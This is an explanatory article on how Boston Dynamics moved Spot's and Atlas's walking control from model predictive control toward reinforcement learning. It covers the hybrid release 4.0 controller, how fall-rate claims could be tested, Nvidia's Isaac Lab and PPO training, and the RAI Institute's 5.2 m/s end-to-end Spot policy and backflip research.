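# Boston Dynamics' move to reinforcement learning for Spot and Atlas, and its work with Nvidia

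## How legged robots are controlled, by model and by learning

Boston Dynamics is an American company that builds walking robots, founded by Marc Raibert in 1992 as a spin-off from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its engineers have historically made robots walk by modeling the machine's physics and having a computer calculate, many times a second, which forces would keep it upright and moving. In March 2024 the company announced that Spot, its four-legged robot, now walked with help from a neural network that had learned by trial and error in simulation, a method called reinforcement learning (RL). It has since applied RL to Atlas, its humanoid. One robot can run both kinds of control at once, so it is hard to tell from watching the robots how far learning has replaced the older method.

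### The robots and the organisations

Spot has been on general sale since 2020. According to Boston Dynamics, customers use it to inspect factories, help decommission nuclear plants and get around frozen Arctic mines. Atlas is the name of two robots. The company built the first, which was hydraulic, with money from DARPA, the US military's research agency, unveiled it in 2013 and retired it in April 2024. A day later it unveiled the second, an all-electric robot meant for industrial work.

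Hyundai Motor Group, the South Korean carmaker, completed its purchase of a controlling interest in Boston Dynamics from Japan's SoftBank in June 2021 (Boston Dynamics, 2021). SoftBank kept a minority stake, and in July 2026 it exercised an option to sell Hyundai the last 9.65%. That sale would make the group the sole owner, counting the 22.5% that its chair, Chung Euisun, held personally. Nam (2026), in *Hyundai Motor Group to take full ownership of Boston Dynamics*, reported that Hyundai was still reviewing the purchase under its internal procedures. Reuters' *Boston Dynamics appoints ex-Amazon executive Rohit Prasad as CEO* (2026), from October, describes the company only as owned by Hyundai Motor Group, so it is unclear from that report whether the sale has been completed.

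Raibert now leads the Robotics and AI Institute (RAI Institute), a separate research organisation that Hyundai launched in 2022 as the Boston Dynamics AI Institute. Nvidia, the American chip designer, supplies the Isaac Lab simulation software for training robots and the small Jetson computers that run trained networks on the robot.

### Planning from a physical model

A walking robot needs control at several speeds: setting its path, setting the pattern of steps along that path, and very quickly correcting posture and step timing when a foot slips. Boston Dynamics has usually used model predictive control (MPC) for this, which treats the robot's next moments as an optimisation problem.

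The engineer starts with a model of the robot, an equation that gives its next state from its present one:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

Here x(t) is the state at time step t (the body's position, tilt and speed, say) and u(t) is the control, such as the force with which each foot pushes on the ground. Given a starting state and a list of future pushes, the computer can apply f over and over and predict where the body will be at each step. To choose between lists it needs a measure of how bad each one is. So the engineer also writes a cost, ℓ, for a single time step, which grows as the body strays from the commanded speed or height and as the motors work harder. The computer adds this up over a short horizon of N steps:

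J = ℓ(x(t+1), u(t)) + ℓ(x(t+2), u(t+1)) + … + ℓ(x(t+N), u(t+N−1))

It then searches for the list of pushes with the lowest J that stays within the robot's physical limits. Motors have a maximum torque, joints have end stops, and a foot can push on the floor but not pull on it.

Suppose the horizon is half a second, in steps of 25 milliseconds. The computer works out twenty future pushes, sends the first to the motors and discards the other nineteen. Then it reads the sensors and solves the whole problem again from the robot's actual state. It replans because predictions drift, and after half a second the body would no longer be where the old plan assumed. Planning all twenty pushes is still useful because it rules out a first push that helps now but leaves no foot free to catch the body afterwards.

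Engineers value MPC largely because they can see what it is doing. Boston Dynamics describes such controllers as typically "intuitive, debuggable", and adds that its staff can tune them for looks as well as function. The numbers in the model and the limits have physical meanings. If the robot sways too much, an engineer can increase the penalty on swaying. If it must carry a heavier load, the engineer changes the mass in f, and the next plan accounts for the load. After a fall, engineers can compare the predicted motion with the real one and look for where they diverged.

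The weak point of MPC is the model, f. MPC works well when f behaves much as the real robot does, and when engineers can express the surroundings and the goal as costs and limits. Friction is the simplest example of what goes wrong otherwise. A foot slides when the sideways force on it exceeds the load on the foot multiplied by the coefficient of friction, which measures how well the two surfaces grip. A robot of about 33 kg that trots with two feet on the ground at a time puts about 160 N on each. If the model assumes a coefficient of 0.6, a foot can push sideways with up to about 96 N, so the plan can include an 80 N push to correct a stumble. If the floor is wet and the true coefficient is 0.3, the limit is only 48 N, so the foot slides and the body receives at least 32 N less than planned. After a tenth of a second, the body's speed is off by about 0.1 metres per second and the foot is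 out of place.

Replanning from a new measurement corrects the computer's record of where the body is, but it leaves the friction limit in the optimisation at 96 N, so the next plan may well contain another push that the floor cannot support. The engineer could set the friction coefficient to 0.3 for every floor, but the robot would then use only half its available grip on dry concrete. Or the engineer could add code that detects slips and lowers the coefficient, which is one more special case to write and test. Boston Dynamics gives the example of a customer's site where Spot has to step over the edge of a container for catching liquids, without tripping or slipping on a floor that may be wet or greasy. Engineers can patch any one case like this, but the company was concerned about how to keep adding patches without making the robot worse everywhere else.

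The robot also has to finish each optimisation within milliseconds, so engineers simplify f, often by treating the body as a single rigid block. They commonly fix the schedule of steps before the optimisation begins, because choosing where and when each foot lands is a much harder search. Before 2024, Spot's controller avoided that search by comparing dozens of MPC solutions with different steps.

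### Training a policy by trial and error

RL does most of the searching in advance, off the robot. It produces a policy, a neural network that turns what the robot senses into commands. Training finds good values for the network's many adjustable numbers, usually written θ.

A simulated robot acts under the current policy for an episode, which ends when the robot falls or the time runs out. At every step a formula called the reward function gives the behaviour a score, r. The training algorithm adjusts θ to maximise the expected sum of discounted rewards:

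E[ r(0) + γ r(1) + γ² r(2) + … ]

E is the average over many episodes, and γ, the discount factor, is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99 and fifty commands a second, a reward one second away counts for about 60% of an immediate one, and a reward five seconds away for about 8%. A fall a minute away therefore has almost no effect on the total.

At the start, the commands are close to random and the simulated robot collapses. The algorithm tries small variations, records which led to more reward than usual in that situation, and shifts θ to make those commands more likely. It repeats this on a very large scale, with more than a million simulations for Spot. Engineers normally freeze θ once training ends. The network on the robot then only has to compute a command from the latest sensor readings, which takes far less computation than solving an optimisation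 problem.

In the traditional approach, as Boston Dynamics describes it, engineers devise a detailed strategy, write it in a language such as C++, and test it on the robot. With RL, they write the scenarios to simulate and the reward function, and training produces the strategy. For example, instead of programming how to recover from a slip, they simulate a slippery floor and penalize falling. This suits problems that are easy to simulate but whose good solutions are hard to describe, and walking over varied terrain is a reasonable candidate.

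The company says engineers "need only" do these two things, which understates the work. For example, a reward function might give one point for each second the robot follows the operator's command and subtract 100 for a fall. Early in training, a gait that falls every 80 seconds earns 80 points and loses 100, while a robot that ignores the command and stands still scores zero, so training will favour standing still. If the engineer cuts the penalty to 10, that gait scores well above zero, but even a gait that falls every 15 seconds now beats standing still. Reward functions for real robots have more terms (Spot's covers following navigation commands, not falling, and not bumping its body into things), and the engineer has to balance them.

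Reinforcement learning also relies on a hand-built model of the physics, because the simulator contains its own f. But this model does not have to produce an answer on the robot within milliseconds, so it can be more detailed, and engineers can run it with many different values for the quantities they are unsure of.

Learned policies are harder to interpret than model-based controllers. None of the numbers in θ stands for friction or body height, so engineers can't fix a stumble by correcting a single line. Learned policies also enforce limits less strictly. An MPC plan has to stay within the friction limit in its model, even if that limit is wrong, whereas RL usually represents a limit as a penalty, so a trained policy may exceed it when the reward for doing so outweighs the penalty.

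### From the simulator to the floor

A policy that walks perfectly in simulation may fall over at once on a real robot, a difference engineers call the sim-to-real gap. Real motors respond with a delay, gears flex, sensors are noisy, and rubber feet grip the ground in ways that simulators only approximate. Training can widen this gap because it rewards any movement that works in the simulator, including those that work only because the simulator is wrong. If simulated feet always have a friction coefficient of 0.6, nothing in training discourages an 80 N sideways push, and the policy will slip on the same wet patch as the MPC planner.

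The usual remedy is domain randomization, varying the simulated conditions so that the policy also works in conditions it was not trained on. Boston Dynamics varied stair dimensions, terrain roughness and ground friction, among other properties. The average in the formula above then runs over the simulated worlds as well as the episodes in each.

In the friction example, suppose each episode draws a coefficient at random between 0.2 and 1.0. The 80 N push needs at least 0.5, so it would slip in three episodes out of eight. Training will now favour behaviour that works for most draws, such as shorter steps, gentler pushes or a quick extra step when a foot starts to move. If the network also receives a short history of joint readings, the policy can adapt to the floor without explicitly estimating friction. A foot that has travelled further than commanded is a sign of a slippery floor, so the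 policy can be cautious there and still push hard on dry ground, unlike an MPC planner that uses one cautious coefficient for every floor.

Randomization covers only the conditions engineers thought to vary, and only within the ranges they chose. Ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1 lies outside the range above, and widening the range to include it may make the robot move too cautiously everywhere. Boston Dynamics claims only that its trained policy works better on average across the simulated environments, and asks how anyone could know that the real fleet will improve. The average can rise while performance on one kind of staircase gets worse, so engineers still have to test case by case, and on hardware.

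### Dividing the work between model and policy

With MPC alone, engineers write everything that determines how the robot moves: the model, the objective function, the limits and the rules for selecting steps. A hybrid controller can replace just part of this with a learned policy. In one natural split, the policy makes the decisions that are hard to describe, such as when and where to step, and MPC calculates the forces.

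Boston Dynamics chose a hybrid for Spot in 2024 to keep what the existing controller already did well. The drawback, according to the company, is that this "largely imposes the limitations of the modeling on the full control system". If the underlying MPC assumes a regular, repeating gait, a policy on top of it can adjust that gait but cannot make the robot scramble. When the company paired a learned policy with a model-based controller that did not make this assumption, Spot climbed boxes more than 70 cm high. A hybrid also makes it hard to tell what caused an improvement, since the engineered part may have contributed as much as the learned one.

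An end-to-end policy sets the targets for the robot's joints directly, with no MPC between it and the motors. The name is slightly overstated, because a simple feedback loop written by engineers still turns each target angle into a motor torque, pushing harder the further the joint is from its target, and an operator or navigation program usually still tells the robot where to go. But no part of the controller has to predict the body's motion from an explicit model or check a planned force against a friction limit. The robot is therefore no longer bound by the model's assumptions, but it also loses the protection they gave. An end-to-end policy also requires direct access to the joints, which Boston Dynamics licenses to researchers as part of a kit for Spot.

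University groups had put policies of this kind on real robots well before 2024. By 2019, researchers at ETH Zurich had trained one in simulation and run it on ANYmal, a four-legged robot. A group at Oregon State University did similar work with the two-legged Cassie. Boston Dynamics adopted the method later, starting with the more conservative hybrid on its customers' robots.

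## The learned controller on customers' Spot robots

The main account of the hybrid is Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a blog post of 19 March 2024 about release 4.0 of Spot's software. Customers received the new controller as an ordinary update to robots they already owned, so it had to be at least as reliable as the existing controller, which already worked well. *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (2025), a paper from the RAI Institute, describes the change as the first time Boston Dynamics included RL in its control software.

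### Choosing among dozens of plans

Spot's old controller ran many MPC planners in parallel. Each started from a different proposal for where and when the feet should land, and took into account the robot's state, the roughness of the ground and any obstacles. A scoring function then rated each plan, and the robot carried out the one with the highest score. Spot compared dozens of plans this way in less than a millisecond.

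This allowed one controller to handle quite different situations. On stairs, Spot needs a careful sequence of steps that keeps its feet well away from the edges, so that a small error does not cause a fall. After a slip, it needs a fast recovery step, even if it is awkward. Because both kinds of plan were always available, the controller could switch between them as soon as the scores changed.

Spot already went hundreds of hours between falls on average under this system, but Boston Dynamics gives two reasons for changing it. Running so many planners in parallel took up a lot of the onboard computer's capacity, which used time and energy. The scoring function was also hard to change safely. If engineers made it penalise long steps more heavily to reduce falls on greasy floors, Spot would choose plans with short steps more often there, as intended. But Spot would also use the same function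 on stairs, where a shorter step might put a foot on the edge of a tread.

### What release 4.0 changed

The hybrid keeps the model-based controller and adds a learned policy that removes the need to run many MPC plans at once. Boston Dynamics also describes the release as a combination of RL and MPC in its introduction to a video by Paul Domanico, one of its robotics engineers. Customers' robots therefore did not switch from MPC to RL in 2024.

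Boston Dynamics trained the policy in the randomized simulations described earlier. Previously, when Spot fell in a new way, engineers had to adjust the scoring function by hand and then find out what else the change had affected. Now they can add the greasy floor to the simulated scenarios and retrain on old and new scenarios together, so that the algorithm looks for behaviour that does well on all of them. This balances competing demands better, but retraining can change any of the numbers in the network, so the company still has to test each new policy broadly, including in situations where nobody meant to change the robot's behaviour.

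### Testing before release

Boston Dynamics began with simulated benchmarks of increasing difficulty. In one, engineers kept lowering the floor's friction to find the slipperiest surface the robot could cross reliably. They also collected statistics to check that the policy did better in the scenarios they wanted to improve and no worse in hundreds of others that the old controller already handled well.

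Engineers can easily repeat a simulated scenario enough times to detect even a small drop in performance. But these tests may share the simulator's mistakes. A policy that has learned to depend on unrealistically good grip will pass a test that has the same unrealistic grip.

The company then installed the policy on a fleet of test robots, which it runs day and night, indoors and outdoors, on different stairs and floor materials and in simulated weather. Together the robots run for more than 2,000 hours a week, equivalent to about twelve robots running nonstop. Engineers track the fleet's performance on a dashboard and review the logs the robots upload.

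When a test robot fell or had trouble moving, engineers tried to reproduce the problem in simulation. If they succeeded, they added it to the scenarios used for either training or evaluation. Once the policy has trained on a scenario, that scenario is no longer an independent test of it. This process gives engineers no way to train out problems that the simulator cannot reproduce, which may well include falls caused by inaccuracies in the simulator.

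Boston Dynamics released the policy to customers after thousands of hours of running, counting both simulation and real robots.

### How much less often Spot falls

The company says that Spot is now less likely to fall, "even on extremely slick or irregular surfaces", and that it has seen the benefit on customers' robots as well as its own. It does not say how much less likely, since the post gives a rough fall rate only for the old controller.

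Boston Dynamics had made similar claims before it used RL. It listed more reliable stair climbing and better performance on slippery surfaces as features of Spot's release 2.0. Beilstein, writing for the trade site Manufacturing.net, described another early release whose improved gaits made the robot more stable on wet floors. These improvements may all have been real, but readers can't tell from the wording whether RL improved Spot more than ordinary engineering had.

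A reliable number would have taken some work to get. As an illustration, assume that the old controller averaged 300 hours between falls. A test fleet running 2,000 hours a week would then record about 7 falls a week. By chance alone, some weeks would bring 4 and others 10, so engineers would have to run each controller for long enough that the difference stood out from this variation. If a and b are the average weekly falls under the old and new controllers, the time needed on each is roughly:

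weeks = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (a + b) / (a − b)²

The 1.96 keeps the chance of finding a difference where none exists to 5% (the significance level). The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the assumed size (its power).

If the new controller halves the rate, from 6.7 falls a week to 3.3, the formula gives about 7 weeks on each controller, with about 47 falls on the old one and 23 on the new. If it cuts the rate by 20%, to 5.3 a week, the formula gives about 53 weeks on each. The formula also assumes that falls are independent, but one robot may fall repeatedly at the same awkward spot, and the test would then take longer.

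Boston Dynamics could shorten this test. It probably had a long record of the old controller's falls. If that record gave a precise fall rate, the company would only need to test the new controller, which would take about 4 weeks to confirm that the rate had halved and about 6 months to confirm a 20% cut. It could also test on courses where the robots fall more often, but the result would apply to those courses and not to a customer's factory. "Thousands of hours" is probably enough to catch a new policy that makes robots fall twice as often as the old controller did, but on these assumptions it is too little to confirm a modest improvement.

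Customers' robots could provide much more data. By March 2024 they had walked more than 250,000 km and were adding nearly 40,000 km every three months. They covered almost all of that distance before release 4.0, using the old controller. GretAi's *Boston Dynamics Releases Updated Spot Variant for Research Purposes* (2024), a blog item about a talk by the company's chief technology officer, Aaron Saunders, gives an average of one fall every 50 km as a sign of how much Spot has improved. It does not say which controller the figure describes. The new one had only just come out, so a fleet-wide average would probably reflect mostly the old one.

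At one fall every 50 km, the customer fleet would have about 800 falls every three months, or 60 a week. By the same formula, if customers' robots report their falls, Boston Dynamics could have detected a 20% reduction after about 6 weeks on each controller, compared with a year for the test fleet.

Even then, the comparison could hide an improvement in the controller. The company says better walking lets customers send Spot into parts of their sites that used to be hard to reach. If they do, the robots will spend more time on bad ground, and falls per kilometre could stay the same even though the controller is better. A fair test would compare the same routes before and after the update.

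### Inspecting a controller that nobody wrote by hand

One reasonable objection to using a neural network in any part of Spot's controller is that failures become harder to diagnose. When a robot fell under the old controller, an engineer could in principle look up the plans it had evaluated, see their scores and work out why the wrong one was selected. With a learned policy, engineers can only record the network's inputs and outputs and replay the situation with small changes.

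In practice, Boston Dynamics has answered the objection by testing the policy heavily and keeping MPC in the loop. The company says it learned years ago that it needed tests at a representative scale before it could be confident in any software change, and it put the learned policy through the same process as hand-written code. The old controller was easier to read than the new one, but engineers could read every line of its scoring function and still not be sure what a change would do on other terrain. This weakens the objection somewhat.

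Testing is less useful for rare failures. Suppose a customer wants to know that a dangerous movement happens less than once in 100,000 hours. To be 95% confident from testing alone, Boston Dynamics would need about 300,000 hours of testing without seeing the movement, which would take a fleet running 2,000 hours a week almost three years. It would have to start again after every retraining, unless it could show that the retraining made no difference to that movement. Engineers could not settle the question by reading the code either, but with a model-based controller they can at least rule out some commands in advance by writing limits into the optimisation.

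Keeping MPC preserves some of that advantage, since engineers can still examine the model-based part of the hybrid as before. This protection is only partial, because a plan can respect every limit in the model and still be a bad choice for the ground under the robot.

Boston Dynamics acknowledges that keeping MPC also keeps most of the model's limitations. In the box-climbing test, the robot used a controller that customers' robots don't have and climbed boxes roughly as high as it stands, which gives an idea of what customers' robots give up. The post presents the test as research and gives no success rate. Boston Dynamics said it was testing "totally different architectures" for situations that break the model's assumptions more severely.

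### What customers' records can show

Boston Dynamics still describes the benefit in general terms. In a retrospective on Spot, it says that RL helped the robot stay more stable and recover more reliably from trips and slips. The headline features of its 2026 releases concern inspection. Robotics 24/7's *Boston Dynamics releases Spot and Orbit 5.1 update* (2026) covered release 5.1 in January under the heading of facilities inspection, and the company promoted that release's new camera and seven built-in dances. For release 5.2, it advertised automatic work orders and connections to customers' other software.

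The most detailed recent figures come from GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker that announced a wider rollout of Spot on 17 November 2026, according to Targeted News Service. International Business Times' *Robot Dog Spot Logs 90,000 Inspections as Boston Dynamics Expands GlobalFoundries Deal* (2026) reported the companies' figures for Singapore, where two Spots had walked nearly 900 km since April and completed more than 90,000 inspections, with a mission success rate of 99%. The robots work in the cramped spaces beneath the production floor, among pumps and pipes.

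The older claims of 50 km and hundreds of hours between falls agree if the company counts the hours a robot spends standing and charging. Each Singapore robot has averaged only about 2 km a day, and at that pace 50 km takes about 25 days, or 600 hours. A robot walking continuously at one metre per second would cover the same distance in about 14 hours.

The 99% success rate is harder to interpret. Evertiq's *GlobalFoundries to test Atlas humanoid robots in its fabs* (2026) applies it to inspections, in which case as many as 900 of them failed. If it refers to missions, each of which may include many inspections, there were far fewer failures. If a mission consists of 50 inspections, for example, the robots attempted about 1,800 missions and 18 failed. At the early 2024 rate of one fall every 50 km, two robots covering 900 km would fall about 18 times. The 99% could therefore mean that Spot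 still fell that often and every fall ended a mission, or that it never fell and the 18 missions failed for other reasons.

Missions can fail for many reasons besides poor balance. Boston Dynamics says that at a GlobalFoundries plant, Spot takes thermal readings and reads analog gauges on pumps, motors and gas systems, using computer-vision models from a partner company, Levatas. Such a mission could fail because the software misreads a gauge or because someone has left a cart in the aisle. Boston Dynamics has improved these parts of the system too. The Robot Report described an update that allowed Spot to avoid carts, wires and ladders, find a way around larger obstacles, and recharge at the nearest dock during a long mission. Each of these changes could raise the success rate even if the robot's balance stayed the same.

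The growth in Spot's workload is also weak evidence of how well it walks. Nexithon Technologies' *Atlas Enters a Chip Fab Four Years After Spot Learned the Route* (2026) reported that GlobalFoundries moved 875 routine inspections onto Spot in two weeks, but that mostly reflects how quickly staff can set up new inspections.

GlobalFoundries has used Spot at its plant in Burlington, Vermont, for more than four years, so its robots were working there both before and after release 4.0. If the company logged falls on routes that stayed the same, those logs would come much closer to isolating the new controller's effect than the success rate in Singapore does.

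## Experiments with Spot policies trained in Nvidia's simulator

Researchers can use the RL Researcher Kit to test how Spot moves under an end-to-end policy. Records from customers' robots can't show this because those robots run the hybrid controller. Boston Dynamics developed the kit with Nvidia and the AI Institute (now the RAI Institute) and announced it at Nvidia's GTC conference in March 2024. On its sign-up page for early adopters, *Spot RL Researcher Kit*, the company offered a licence key for controlling Spot's joints and said it planned a full release later that year.

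### What the kit contains

Spot's ordinary programming interface lets a developer set where the robot goes or how fast it walks, while Boston Dynamics' own controller determines how the legs move. It doesn't let the developer replace that controller, but the kit's joint-level interface lets an outside program set a target for each of the 12 leg joints directly.

Without the standard controller, a badly trained policy can make the robot fall. According to Boston Dynamics' product page, *Reinforcement Learning Research Kit*, the package includes a premium repair service but no developer support. Buyers also get brackets and cables for mounting a Jetson AGX Orin computer, which they have to buy separately, and a model of Spot for Isaac Lab with the robot's masses, inertias and actuators. Without the model, each laboratory would have to estimate those values itself before training a policy.

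### Thousands of robots on one graphics card

A researcher using Isaac Lab builds one prototype, such as a Spot on a patch of ground, and the software copies it thousands of times. Nvidia's technical report *Isaac Lab* (2025) explains how the software keeps the copies in shared arrays on the graphics processor (GPU). With 4,096 Spots, for example, the joint angles form a table of 4,096 rows and 12 columns. GPUs are designed to do the same arithmetic on many rows at once, so they can update all the robots together. The policy reads from these tables and writes its commands back to them, which avoids slow data transfers between the GPU and the main processor.

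At each control step, the software applies every robot's command, advances the physics several times and computes the rewards. It resets any robot that has fallen to a starting position while the others continue.

Nvidia's *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* describes a 2024 demonstration in which 4,096 simulated Spots learned to walk on flat ground, following commands to move forwards, move sideways or turn. Training took 15,000 iterations, or about 4 hours, on a single RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, and ran at 85,000 to 95,000 frames per second.

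A frame in Isaac Lab's benchmarks is one control step of one robot, regardless of how many physics steps that involves. Four hours at 90,000 frames per second is therefore about 1.3 billion control steps. At 50 steps per second, the rate the RAI Institute used for its own Spot policy, that is 26 million seconds, or roughly 300 days of walking. Each simulated robot contributed less than two hours of it. Each completed about 22 control steps per second of computing time, less than half the speed of a real robot, so the time saved came entirely from running many robots at once.

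### How PPO uses the data

Nvidia trained the network with proximal policy optimization (PPO). *Bridging the Gap* (Sabatini, Li and Hutter, 2026) calls PPO the de facto standard for legged robots. In each iteration, every simulated robot runs the current policy for a short time, which was about 20 control steps, or 0.4 seconds, in Nvidia's demonstration. A second network, the critic, estimates how much reward a robot usually gets from a given situation. A command's advantage, A, is the reward it led to minus this estimate.

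A large change based on such short bursts could easily ruin a gait that already works, so PPO limits how much it can gain from each update. Let ρ be the probability of a command under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. PPO maximises the average, over all the commands it has just recorded, of:

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

The clip function keeps ρ between the two bounds, and ε is commonly 0.2. If a command has an advantage of 2, making it 20% more likely raises this expression from 2 to 2.4. Making it 50% more likely also gives 2.4, so there is no incentive to make a change that large in one update.

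PPO then discards the recorded data and collects more with the new policy. This waste hardly matters in simulation, where 300 days of walking takes an afternoon, but it would rule out using PPO on a real robot. Sabatini and colleagues modified another algorithm, soft actor-critic, which stores and reuses old data, and matched PPO's performance in simulation on seven different legged robots. They hope that robots could use it to keep learning after leaving the simulator.

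### From the graphics card to the robot

Nvidia's policy was a small network with layers of 512, 256 and 128 artificial neurons. If it had 48 inputs and 12 outputs, like the RAI Institute's policy, it had about 190,000 adjustable numbers. Running it 50 times a second would take roughly 10 million multiplications a second, which is very little for a Jetson AGX Orin. The computer's capacity would matter much more for a policy that also processed camera images.

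For the demonstration, Nvidia connected the Orin to a real Spot by Ethernet cable and let a person steer with a PlayStation gamepad. Nvidia says the robot performed similarly in simulation and in reality, and supports this with videos, but gives no speeds, distances or number of falls. The demonstration is good evidence that the kit works from end to end and that training takes little compute, but little evidence of how well Spot walks with the policy.

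### The RAI Institute's running policy

Nvidia credits its training environment to four researchers at the AI Institute: A.J. Miller, Fangzhou Yu, Michael Brauckmann and Farbod Farshidian. They also wrote *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*, so the two projects are not independent tests of the method. The researchers describe their controller as the first end-to-end RL policy on Spot hardware, and their paper includes the measurements that Nvidia's demonstration lacks.

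Their network receives the velocity and rotation of the body, the direction of gravity, the operator's command, the angle and speed of every joint, and its own previous output. It returns one number, a, for each joint. A simple formula turns that number into a torque, τ:

τ = kp(σa·a + qd − q) − kd·q̇

Here q is the joint's current angle, q̇ is its speed, and qd is its default angle. The scaling factor σa, set to 0.2, converts the network's output into an angle in radians. The first part of the formula acts like a spring that pulls the joint towards the target, with a stiffness kp of 60. The second part acts like a damper that resists movement, with a damping coefficient kd of 1.5.

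For example, if the network outputs 0.5 for a joint at its default angle, the target is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 radians away, and the spring pulls with 60 × 0.1 = 6 N·m. If the joint is already turning towards the target at 2 radians per second, the damper subtracts 1.5 × 2 = 3 N·m, leaving 3 N·m. In training, the simulator recalculated the torque 200 times a second, or four times for each output of the network. Five milliseconds later, the joint is 0.01 radians closer to the target, and if its speed hasn't changed, the torque drops to 2.4 N·m.

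The spring is soft, so the joint often doesn't reach its target. For example, to hold a steady load of 30 N·m, the network has to set a target half a radian (about 29 degrees) beyond the intended angle. It learns in training to produce force by setting targets this way. The policy therefore depends on the stiffness and damping it trained with, and the team used the same values on the robot. Nvidia's troubleshooting guide *Deploying Policies in Isaac Sim* includes a video of a simulated Spot moving poorly because stiffness and damping are set too high.

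Engineers still shaped much of this policy's behaviour through the reward function. Only three of its 16 terms concern the body's velocity. Others cover how high the feet lift, how hard they land, how far apart they stay and which feet should move together. The policy doesn't use MPC, but it still depends on other engineered software. It gets the body's velocity from Boston Dynamics' state estimator, which works out the robot's motion from its sensors.

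### Matching the simulator to the robot

The team's first policies worked on the real Spot, but its joints produced less torque than in simulation, swung the legs forward more slowly and overshot their targets. Randomizing the joints' properties in simulation can make a policy less precise, which is a serious drawback for a robot running near its limits. The team therefore randomized the terrain, the body's mass and the friction with the ground, but tried to find the correct values for the joints.

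The team compared the overall spread of data from the real and simulated robots. They didn't start both robots in the same position, send them the same commands and compare their movements directly, because small errors build up until the two are out of step, and Spot's sensors can't measure everything needed to give the simulated robot the same start. The team ran a policy on the real robot through four sequences of commands, five times each, and repeated the sequences in simulation. The sequences included running at 4 m/s, moving in each direction at 1.5 m/s and following random commands. Then they compared the joint angles, joint speeds and network outputs using two measures.

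The first was the Wasserstein distance, the least movement needed to turn one set of values into the other. If three real knee speeds are 2, 4 and 9 radians per second and three simulated ones are 3, 5 and 13, the values have to move by 1, 1 and 4, an average of 2. The second was the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which can be written as:

MMD² = E[s(x, x′)] + E[s(y, y′)] − 2E[s(x, y)]

In this formula, x and x′ are readings from the real robot, y and y′ are simulated readings, and s scores how similar two readings are. If the simulator is accurate, a real reading resembles a simulated one as closely as it resembles another real one, and the result is zero. Both measures ignore the order of the readings, so a good simulation still scores well after the two robots' movements fall out of sync, but an error that affects only timing could go unnoticed.

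The team then adjusted eight numbers in the simulator: the friction in the hips, the friction in the knees, and six numbers for how much torque a knee can produce at different speeds. They used a search method called CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), which tries a batch of random combinations and draws the next batch from around those that score best. It tested about 1,000 combinations, in 100 batches of 10.

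The results look physically reasonable. The search estimated friction at 0.180 N·m in the knees and only 0.008 N·m in the hips, and the knees have an extra screw mechanism that should add friction. It also found that a knee can produce up to 97 N·m of torque at speeds up to about 9.5 radians per second. Above that speed the limit falls, reaching zero at 25 radians per second. If it falls in a straight line, a knee turning at 15 radians per second has about 63 N·m available. A policy trained without this limit may rely on torque that the knee can't deliver in the fastest part of a stride.

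### Running at 5.2 metres per second

After retraining the policy with the new values, the team ran Spot on a rubberized outdoor track, where it sustained 5.2 m/s, or about 19 km/h. It used a flying trot, a gait in which all four feet leave the ground at once. This gait had failed on the real robot before tuning. The earlier policy had reached 3.7 to 3.8 m/s, and Spot's standard controller has a top speed of 1.6 m/s.

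| Controller | Top speed | Compared with standard |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Spot controller | 1.6 m/s | 1 |
| End-to-end policy before tuning | 3.7–3.8 m/s | about 2.3 times |
| End-to-end policy after tuning | 5.2 m/s | 3.25 times |

The comparison between the two learned policies is more informative. Both ran on the same robot with the same kind of control, so the gain of about 40% is good evidence that a more accurate simulator helped. However, the team also made small changes to the reward function before retraining, which may have contributed to the gain. They don't report repeating the training to see how much the top speed varies between runs.

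The comparison with the standard controller is much weaker evidence about RL and MPC. The team took the figure of 1.6 m/s from Spot's published specifications. It is the top speed of a product that has to climb stairs, carry equipment and work near people, and that Boston Dynamics did not design for sprinting. An MPC controller built for speed, with the same direct access to the joints, might also go much faster than 1.6 m/s, but the team did not test one.

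They also tested the policy on plexiglass sheets covered in soap and water. Spot recovered from slips and stayed up after one of its knees hit the surface. Staying up was impressive because training ended an episode whenever a leg touched the ground above the foot, so the policy had no practice at carrying on afterwards. The RAI Institute has published videos of Spot walking on the sheets and of people pushing it there. But the researchers don't give the surface's coefficient of friction or the number of attempts or falls. These tests can't be compared with the hundreds of hours between falls that Boston Dynamics reported for its old controller, so the new policy could be three times as fast and still fall far more often.

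The policy also has no vision, so it senses the ground only through its effect on the body and joints, whereas Spot's standard controller takes obstacles into account when choosing its steps. The simulator still didn't model Spot's limit on the total power its motors can draw. On the real robot, this limit slowed the legs' forward swing even after tuning.

### Backflips and later research

That missing power limit became a bigger problem when engineers tried to make Spot do backflips. In a video about this work that Boston Dynamics released in 2025, the roboticist Arun Kumar explained how pushing the hardware to its limits makes Spot better for customers, according to New Equipment Digest. This is plausible, since a policy that can control a flip may be better at recovering from a bad stumble, but doing a flip doesn't test that.

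*ZEST* (Sleiman, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers from the RAI Institute and Boston Dynamics used PPO in Isaac Lab to train a policy to imitate an animation of each stunt. An artificial force supported the simulated robot early in training and faded as the robot improved. The real Spot performed a handstand, a barrel roll and a series of backflips. It completed the barrel roll even though it spun too fast for its motion sensor to measure.

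The simulated Spot from the running experiments was good enough for most of these stunts, but not for a triple backflip. For that, the researchers also had to model Spot's power-limiting algorithm, the loss of motor strength at high currents, and friction and other losses in the transmission. They estimated some of the losses from recordings of the real robot doing flips. This supports the earlier finding that the simulator's accuracy limits what a policy can do on hardware. The researchers describe the power-limiting algorithm as proprietary and withhold its details, so another laboratory could not fully reproduce their simulator from the paper.

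The backflips are weaker evidence of reliability than the running tests. Sleiman and colleagues report consistent success over multiple trials but don't say how many. They trained a separate policy for each stunt and assumed flat ground that isn't slippery.

Other researchers have used joint-level control for more practical tasks. In *Versatile Loco-Manipulation through Flexible Interlimb Coordination* (2025), a Spot with an arm uses its limbs both to walk and to handle objects. A learned policy and conventional motion planners each supply some of the targets for its 19 leg and arm joints. *Mind the Phase* (2026) studies how neural networks learn to walk, and one of its Isaac Lab training environments uses a Spot with its arm folded away.

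*Sumo* (2026) also combines learning and planning, but reverses the roles they have in the hybrid on customers' robots. The learned policy handles the detailed movement, and MPC determines what the robot should do. The low-level controller is Relic, an existing RL policy that lets Spot walk on three legs and use the fourth, along with its arm and body, to move objects. The MPC planner simulates many possible commands and selects which ones to give Relic.

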